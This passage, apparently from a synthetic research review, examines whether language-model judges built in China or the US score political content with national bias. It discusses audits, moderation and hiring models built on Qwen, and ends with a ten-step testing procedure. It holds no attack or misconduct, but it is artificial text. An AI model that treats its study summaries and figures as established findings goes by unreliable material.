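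Giving the judge its instructions in English would probably not solve the problem. Bladon and Bent varied the language of the scenario, which corresponds to the article in news judging, separately from the language of the question. Mistral's score on the "more justifiably" question was −3.02 when both were in English and −0.03 when only the scenario was in Chinese, about the same as when both were in Chinese. For Qwen, the scenario's language and the question's language both mattered.

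A study could have every judge score each article in its original language and in translation, and give the instructions in both languages. If the score changes, researchers would still need to check whether the translation altered the tone, since a phrase like "reckless provocation" may have no equally loaded equivalent in the other language. Testing only English versions would avoid some of this problem but could miss much of the effect of the developer's country.

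Smaller languages may need separate checks. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web text available for training in Uyghur. A judge that learned the language from such text might treat official phrases as neutral and give them a low subjectivity score. Judges from every country could make the same error, in which case finding it would require people who read Uyghur.

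## Judges in use: bias audits, moderation and screening

Audits of geopolitical bias often produce thousands of answers, so researchers have another language model label them. If that judge has the same national bias as one of the models under test, it can skew the audit's result. Companies also use automatic judges to moderate discussions and screen job applicants. Several groups tested such judges for Chinese political bias in autumn 2026.

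### An OpenAI judge for an OpenAI model

In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They began with 1,200 Chinese-language news stories from a platform that tracks online trolls. OpenAI's o3-mini turned each story into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about a factory laying off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high then answered every question in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, for a total of 7,200 answers.

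OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of Chinese state propaganda, such as slogans and the handling of dissent. It also scored negative framing of the United States. An answer counted as "propaganda" if it scored 1 or more on any of the five signs, and as "anti-US" if it scored 1 or more for negative framing. The table shows the share of answers with each label.

| Language | DeepSeek, propaganda | o3-mini-high, propaganda | DeepSeek, anti-US | o3-mini-high, anti-US |
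|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

The models differ clearly on anti-US sentiment but much less on propaganda, where the largest gap is 24 answers out of 1,200. On finance questions in simplified Chinese, GPT-4o found propaganda more often in o3-mini-high's answers (9.8%) than in DeepSeek's (7.8%).

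The audit is circular because one OpenAI model wrote the questions and another, GPT-4o, graded answers that included those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Awuni and colleagues found that judges can favour answers from their own model family, so GPT-4o may have graded o3-mini-high's answers more leniently than the others. The labels also don't cover American propaganda or hostility to China, so the audit could not have detected a bias towards the United States in o3-mini-high.

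GPT-4o could also have been too lenient towards both models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o's own answers were friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A judge that treats official Chinese phrasing as normal would miss some propaganda in Chinese answers.

### How much the human check helps

One human annotator checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with its propaganda labels for 93% of the DeepSeek answers and 97% of the o3-mini-high answers (kappas of 0.81 and 0.91). Huang and colleagues describe each propaganda sample as 30 flagged and 30 unflagged answers, but their results are consistent only with 15 flagged and 45 unflagged. In that case, the annotator rejected 3 of the 15 flags for DeepSeek and 2 of the 15 for o3-mini-high.

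So the check gives no sign that GPT-4o wrongly flagged DeepSeek's answers at a much higher rate than o3-mini-high's. If the error rates in the check held for all the flags, DeepSeek would still have about 90 propaganda answers and o3-mini-high about 68.

The check is much weaker at detecting any propaganda that GPT-4o missed. The annotator found none in the 45 unflagged answers from o3-mini-high. Even if those answers were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), or more than 200 missed answers, compared with the 79 that GPT-4o flagged. The annotator also found no anti-US sentiment in 30 answers from o3-mini-high, but the true rate could be as high as 9.5%, nearly twice DeepSeek's highest measured rate.

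Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these figures measure agreement with one person, not whether that person was right. A reader from mainland China or the United States might judge differently.

Some audits report even less about their judge. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, covers a test by Interpretic AI, a company that publishes a version of Qwen with the censorship removed. An unnamed language model classified 98 of 113 sensitive questions as censored by the original Qwen and 4 as censored by the modified version. The company does not say whether a person checked any of these classifications. By contrast, Abboud and colleagues tested their own judge in *Poli-Bias*.

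### A wider audit with a Western standard

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes an audit in which Vals AI, a company that tests language models, asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in five languages. An answer counts as leaning pro-China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Scores run from −1 to +1, where +1 is the most pro-China.

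This definition makes the audit's viewpoint clear, but a score of zero is then neutral only by a Western standard. Taken literally, the definition also counts agreement with an official position as a lean even when the position is factually correct.

The main chart ranks 25 models, including ten Chinese models from nine developers and eleven American ones. The six models ranked most pro-China are all Chinese, and the Chinese model ranks as more pro-China in 106 of the 110 possible Chinese-American pairs. This is stronger evidence of a national pattern than a comparison of DeepSeek with a few American models, but it concerns what models write rather than how they judge.

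The models' rankings did not always match their developers' countries. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 ranked as more pro-China than four of the Chinese models, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked as less pro-China than three American ones. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described extensive documentation. Some models from other countries occasionally repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. An audit that counted only refusals would miss much of the pro-China lean.

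The results also changed, sometimes substantially, when models had to answer yes or no, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the test expected. Automatic judges usually have to answer in a fixed format, so a model's lean in free text may be a poor guide to its scores. Telling models that they were working for a company in the United States generally made them less pro-China.

### Decision models in moderation and hiring

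Ozerov found that "decision models", which are automatic judges for use inside other software, also assign high probabilities to some pro-China positions. These models receive a description of a case and a set of possible answers, such as "hire" and "reject", and return probabilities instead of text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced the best-known one, Jev, from the San Francisco company TypeSafe. Two weeks after Jev's release, TypeSafe's chief executive said that a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were using it, according to *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (IANS, 2026).

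The IANS story summarises an article by Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville and Shelly Shih in The Strategist, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) publishes. They found that decision models built on Chinese foundation models were likely to remove jokes about Xi Jinping when moderating a discussion board. When screening job applicants, the models tended not to choose people whose interests included supporting Xinjiang independence. Western companies' products showed the same bias if they were built on a Chinese model, often Qwen.

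These findings don't necessarily apply to Jev. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) points out that TypeSafe has published neither Jev's weights nor a model card, the usual description of how a model was made, so customers have little information about its lineage.

IANS does not report how many models or cases the researchers tested, or mention any neutral comparison. Without one, the hiring result is hard to interpret, because a model might reject anyone who lists a separatist cause on a job application, including a supporter of Catalan independence. The jokes about Xi also need to be compared with jokes about other leaders.

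The right moderation decision also depends on the forum's rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the Chinese app WeChat blocked a private message that joked about Xi and immortality. A model that removes such a joke from an Australian discussion board may be wrongly applying a Chinese platform's rule. A test could check this by stating the board's rules in the instructions.

In its article on decision models, ASPI calls on Australia and other democracies to make companies disclose their models' foundations, to test those models for Chinese political bias and to encourage the use of Western ones. No developer appears to have replied publicly to the article. ASPI's report *The Party's AI* (2025), which the Human Rights Foundation (2025) supported, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI for censorship and surveillance.

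### Matched requests about China and elsewhere

A test by the company Hirundo includes the comparisons missing from IANS's account. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) describes 496 pairs of requests to an AI system, each with one request about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. Decision models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each request should be restricted. The "China gap" is the average rating for the China requests minus the average for the others, so a judge that is equally strict with both sets has a gap of zero.

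OpenAI's decision model had a gap of −0.2 and Google's a gap of 5.1. Most of the 17 models built on Qwen had much larger gaps. The table shows those from vendors that built on more than one Qwen model; a dash means Hirundo tested no such product.

| Vendor | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Labs | 1.3 | – | 12.0 | – |
| StartLux Labs | 11.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 | – |
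| AutoTrust | – | – | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Cloudflare | – | – | 15.8 | 10.1 |
| Perplexity | – | 14.1 | – | 16.0 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | – | 18.1 | 20.4 | 23.1 |

Perplexity and Cloudflare are American, like OpenAI and Google, so the developer's country cannot explain their larger gaps. The gap for Perplexity's larger model is 16.2 points larger than OpenAI's and 10.9 points larger than Google's (difference-in-differences). This is the most direct evidence so far that a judge's lineage can affect its decisions about China even when its developer is Western.

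Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen rather than to the vendors' own data, but the vendors seem to matter too. Base Labs and StartLux Labs built on the same small Qwen model, but their gaps were 1.3 and 11.0. Among products built on the largest Qwen model in the table, the gap ranged from 10.1 to 23.1. Hirundo ran each of these products with its vendor's own setup, so the vendors' training and instructions could both have contributed.

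Hirundo also modified the Qwen part of each product. Except in the Base Labs model that already had almost no gap, this reduced the gaps by 46 to 82%, with little change in accuracy on a separate benchmark. The result supports Leybovich's explanation but doesn't prove it, because changing one part of a model can also offset a bias from another part.

Hirundo has a commercial interest in finding a bias that it can remove, and it wrote the test pairs itself. The two requests in a pair concern different events, so the China request could be more sensitive for other reasons. The OpenAI model's near-zero score suggests that the pairs are balanced on average, at least by that model's standards. All 17 products have the same Chinese lineage, so the test provides no evidence about judges built on DeepSeek or Kimi.

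### Foundations that customers cannot see

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over the past year, according to Luria (2026) in Hirundo's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*. Luria also writes that Thomson Reuters' in-house model descends from Qwen and that the legal AI company Harvey built a model on Kimi. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Airbnb and Uber use Qwen. None of these companies is documented as using the models to score news.

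The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the American use of Chinese models is hard to track. Citing research by the technology company Cisco, Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* that country-of-origin labels can also hide a product's lineage.

Further training does not reliably remove a base model's political lean. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded official messaging. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, but the original lean could still reappear.

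### No comparable results for news ratings

Organisations already use automatic judges to monitor news, but none appears to have published results broken down by the judge's country of origin or lineage. The *Media Bias Detector* and the study of Albanian news each used a single American model, so neither can show how a Chinese-built model would have judged the same articles.

The gaps Hirundo measured can't predict news scores, because its test covered decisions about whether an AI system should restrict a request, whereas a news judge rates an article's wording or credibility. But a service that used one of these decision models to filter articles before rating them could lose some of its China coverage, even if the judge rating the rest were unbiased.

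## Second judges, hidden names and mixed panels as checks

Anyone who plans to score news with a language model can test the model for bias first, even if its developer has published nothing about its biases. In *Poli-Bias*, for example, Abboud and colleagues used an American model as the judge to measure geopolitical bias in seven other models, then checked that judge with a Chinese judge, hidden country names and human annotators. The judges compared legal analyses rather than news articles, but the same checks would work for news.

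### An American and a Chinese judge on the same answers

The study has 5,600 pairs of prompts, 800 for each of seven models from the United States, Europe and China. Both prompts in a pair describe the same imaginary violation of international law, such as the bombing of an apartment building, with the attacker and target swapped. The model under test classifies the act, rates its severity or defends one side. Three-quarters of the pairs involve rivals such as Russia and Ukraine. The rest are controls, with invented countries or real ones whose relations are calm.

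The judge compares the two answers and scores how unequally they treat the countries. It gives 0 to 3 points on each of five dimensions (loaded wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility), for a total of 0 to 15. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and none of the seven models came from its developer, Anthropic. Claude scored each pair twice, once with the answers in each order. The two totals matched for only 44% of pairs, so the researchers averaged them.

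Claude scored all seven models as less even-handed about rivals than about the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, then scored the same answers. Its averages for the seven models on the rival pairs were 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude's. That gap is about as large as the full range of Claude's averages, from 2.87 to 4.96.

The two judges still ranked the models almost identically. The rank correlation was 0.93, which for seven models means that two pairs of neighbours traded places. The judges also reached the same conclusion on 19 of 21 questions, such as whether a given model was less even-handed about rivals than about controls.

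Another check needed no judge, because it used a task in which the models rated severity from 1 to 10. All seven models' ratings changed more when rival countries swapped places than when control countries did.

Two students who had not seen the judges' scores also rated 50 pairs. Their agreement with each other was 0.75 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Claude's agreement with the students was 0.50 and GLM's was 0.33. These figures understate how well the judges usually agree with the students, because the researchers picked half of the pairs for strong disagreement between the judges. On the 25 randomly chosen pairs, agreement was 0.81 between the students, 0.69 between Claude and the students, and 0.66 between GLM and the students.

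Of the two judges, Claude scored each dimension about 0.3 points lower than the students did, and GLM scored each about 0.5 points higher.

### The same ranking with different scores

Two judges can agree on which articles are more opinionated than others but disagree on how opinionated each one is. Statisticians call the first kind of agreement consistency and the second absolute agreement. In this invented example, two judges score four articles for subjectivity from 0 to 15:

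| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Both kinds of agreement compare the variance between articles with other sources of variance:

consistency = V(articles) / (V(articles) + V(noise))

absolute agreement = V(articles) / (V(articles) + V(judges) + V(noise))

Here V(articles), the variance of either judge's four scores, is 6.67. V(judges), the variance of the two judges' averages, is 2. The noise is zero because Judge B always gives exactly 2 points more. Consistency is therefore 1, and absolute agreement is 6.67 / 8.67, or 0.77. For Claude and GLM, consistency was 0.89 and absolute agreement was 0.74.

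If a rating service flagged every article that scored 7 or more, Judge A would flag only Article 4, while Judge B would flag Articles 3 and 4. Switching from Judge A to Judge B would double the number of flagged articles, even though the articles and their ranking would stay the same.

A ranking is sure to stay the same only if the difference in severity between judges is the same for every topic. Suppose Articles 2 and 4 are about Dorland, and Judge C gives the same scores as Judge A but adds 3 points to any story about Dorland. Judge C's scores are 2, 7, 6 and 11, so Article 2 now ranks above Article 3. An origin-by-topic interaction can change rankings in the same way.

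Agreement on scores and agreement on rankings are both worth reporting, because judges can differ in how they rank items as well as in how high they score them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, compared one judge each from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Where they agreed poorly on scores, they agreed about as poorly on rankings. Raw percentage agreement can also be misleading. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges' labels for cultural sensitivity overlapped moderately, but that was close to the overlap expected by chance.

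### Hiding the countries from the judge

Abboud and colleagues also hid the countries in 1,050 pairs of answers by replacing their names with "Country X" and "Country Y" and removing capitals, leaders and well-known places. When they replaced only the names, GLM could still identify both countries in about 44% of the pairs involving rivals. When they also removed the other clues, it could do so in about 10%.

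Masking hardly changed the scores. Agreement between Claude's masked and original scores was 0.97, compared with 0.99 when Claude scored the same unmasked answers again. For GLM the figures were 0.95 and 0.98. Masking lowered Claude's scores for rivals by 0.25 points and its scores for invented countries by 0.05. The real countries' identity therefore accounts for about 0.20 points out of 15 (0.13 for GLM).

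These totals measure how unequal two answers are, not which country they favour. Claude also named the country that came out better, and masking affected these choices more than it affected the totals. The table shows how often Claude named China, among pairs of answers where it saw a clear winner.

| Countries | All pairs | Masking sample, names visible | Masking sample, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
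| China and the United States | 24% | 21% | 46% |
| China and India | 34% | 29% | 43% |
| China and the Philippines | 44% | 26% | 38% |
| China and Taiwan | 52% | 70% | 87% |

China's share rose in all four rows when the names were hidden, from 47 of 128 pairs (37%) to 56 of 107 (52%) overall. With the names visible, Claude more often concluded that a model had treated China worse than its rival. Claude may have found such treatment because it expected to, or the names may have helped it notice real cases. Abboud and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations. The samples are small, and a differently worded prompt reversed the overall result for Taiwan.

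We can't tell whether the Chinese judge, GLM, reacted differently, because it tended to favour one of the two placeholder labels whatever country the label stood for. The researchers therefore did not analyse which countries it favoured under masking. The test is reassuring about overall scores, but it doesn't show whether judges favour their developers' countries.

### What a mixed panel cancels

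If judges from rival countries err in opposite directions, their average can be more accurate than either side's score. Suppose an article about the United States deserves 0.55 for fluency, but Western-built judges give it 0.60 and Chinese-built judges give it 0.50. The average of the two scores is 0.55, which is correct.

Averaging the scores cancels the biases only if they are equal and opposite. If only the Chinese-built judges are biased, the average is 0.525, which has half the error of the Chinese-built judges alone but is less accurate than the Western-built judges alone. Even with equal and opposite biases, a panel of three Western-built judges and one Chinese-built judge would give 0.575. If every judge also takes off 0.04 for a style that language models mark down, the balanced panel gives 0.51, and adding more judges will not help.

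Shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same φ could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

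Models from different countries can share errors as much as models from the same country do. The French Mistral Large 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 had a correlation of 0.56, higher than that of the two OpenAI models (0.44). When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

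Neither study used political texts, where national biases might make judges' errors more varied. But a unanimous verdict from American and Chinese judges is weaker evidence than one from the same number of independent judges.

### Image judges and raters from two countries

The most direct evidence on mixed panels comes from a study of images. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) generated 626 pictures of American and Chinese food, clothing and buildings. Three American and three Chinese models, along with five American and five Chinese raters, answered questions such as how good a meal looks, on a scale of 1 to 5. The raters agreed well with others from their own country, but the two groups' scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12).

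The table shows how far the models' ratings were, on average, from each group's.

| Images | Judges | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | All six | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | Three American | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Chinese | Three Chinese | 1.92 | 0.88 |

The Chinese models matched the Chinese raters somewhat better, but the American models also leaned toward the Chinese raters on Chinese images, so most of that lean would remain in a mixed panel. Across all the images, the developer's country shifted the models' relative agreement with the two groups of raters by only about 0.10 points.

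The models' scores were closer to the Chinese raters' scores partly because the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. American raters often gave Chinese images low scores and Chinese raters gave them higher ones, so a judge that avoids low scores can appear to have a cultural preference. Lee and colleagues also included many images because the two groups disagreed about them, so the models may not lean the same way on other material.

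Telling the models to answer as an American moved their ratings towards those of the American raters, but on Chinese images, five of the six models were still closer to the Chinese raters. Giving the models five sample ratings made the lean slightly stronger, whether the samples came from American or Chinese raters.

The images show that a panel can mix countries and still be one-sided, but they can't show which way a panel would lean on news. The models for a news panel should be affordable. Lee and colleagues spent about $1,700 on models for nearly 188,000 ratings, or less than a cent each. Human raters cost more, at $20 an hour, but the study could not have detected the shared lean without them.

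### Correcting for severity

Control topics provide a simple correction for harsh or lenient judges:

corrected score = raw score − (judge's control average − panel's control average)

If a judge averages 0.48 on flood reports and the panel averages 0.54, every score from that judge goes up by 0.06. The only extra work is scoring the control articles.

The correction removes a judge's severity but not any interaction between the judge's origin and the topic. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) likewise notes that a constant severity may be unrealistic when human raters are biased towards some subjects. The correction also leaves errors that the whole panel shares. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, all nine models were more likely than the median human to call comments hateful, so adjusting each to the models' average would not have brought them to the human level.

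Each model also needs its own correction, because models from the same company differed widely in severity. Changing the prompt requires a new correction too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their questions, one OpenAI model's odds of choosing the next higher rating fell by almost half.

### Requiring quotations and reporting each judge

A rubric can require the judge to quote the words behind each score, which lets readers check whether the judge invented a fault. The audit in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) required such quotes. Two American judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, labelled 21,708 answers from seven Chinese models and two others for framing that favours the Chinese government's narrative.

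Three human experts labelled 200 of the answers. When Claude reported such framing, a majority of the experts agreed 86% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5.5. But Claude found only 44% of the cases that the experts found, and GPT-5.5 found 46%. A reader can use a quotation to confirm a reported fault, but not to find one the judge missed.

Missed cases distort comparisons between countries least when judges miss the same share for every country. If the true rates for two countries are 20% and 10% and a judge finds half of the cases in each, the measured rates are 10% and 5%. The ratio is still 2, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. A difference-in-differences would also shrink by half.

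In this audit, Claude missed all six cases that the experts found in the non-Chinese models' answers, but only 17 of the 35 they found in the Chinese models' answers. GPT-5.5 missed about half in each group. Over the whole audit, Claude found government-friendly framing 3.2 times as often in the Chinese models as in the others, while GPT-5.5 found it 1.6 times as often, the same ratio as the experts. Publishing only Claude's figure would have doubled the apparent effect of developer origin.

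Reporting each judge's scores separately takes almost no extra work and exposes such differences, but human labels are still needed to tell which judge is closer to the truth. Separate scores can also show that a judge favours its own output. When Amayuelas and colleagues tested three judges, the one from the Canadian company Cohere rated its own texts even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did.

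### A test before scoring a contested topic

The following procedure combines these checks for someone who wants to score coverage of two rival countries.

1. Define each score in writing, and decide in advance whether the name of a country or outlet may affect it.

2. Choose judges from at least three developers on each side, more if possible, and add some from countries with no stake in the dispute. Record each model's exact version, its lineage and the service that runs it. A Western product built on Qwen should not count as an independent Western judge.

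3. Collect articles about both countries from several outlets, along with control stories. Match the groups for genre and length as closely as possible.

4. Ask readers from both countries, and from a third, to rate about 200 of the articles without seeing the judges' scores. In Kohli's study, the estimate of how much the judges' errors overlapped settled at about that number of items. Keep the groups of readers separate in the analysis.

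5. Have every judge score every article at least twice with the same prompt. If the articles are in different languages, score originals and translations. Save the numerical scores as well as any labels, and count refusals by topic. Check that each judge uses the whole scale, as the researchers behind *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* did.

6. Correct each judge for severity with the control stories. Then calculate the four averages and the difference-in-differences for each quality, treating each developer as a single observation.

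7. Hide the countries in a sample of articles, including leaders, cities and other clues, and ask the judges to guess them. Alternate the placeholder labels so that a preference for "Country X" can't look like a national bias. Score some unmasked articles again to see how much the results vary without any change.

8. Compare each judge with each group of readers, by country covered. Look for errors that all the judges share.

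9. Let the results decide what to publish. If the judges differ only in severity, rankings are safe, but any cut-off needs setting separately for each judge against the human ratings. If the differences depend on the country covered, publish each judge's scores and have people review the disputed articles. If the readers themselves disagree by nationality, report that too instead of averaging it away.

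10. Repeat the test whenever the model, its version or the prompt changes.
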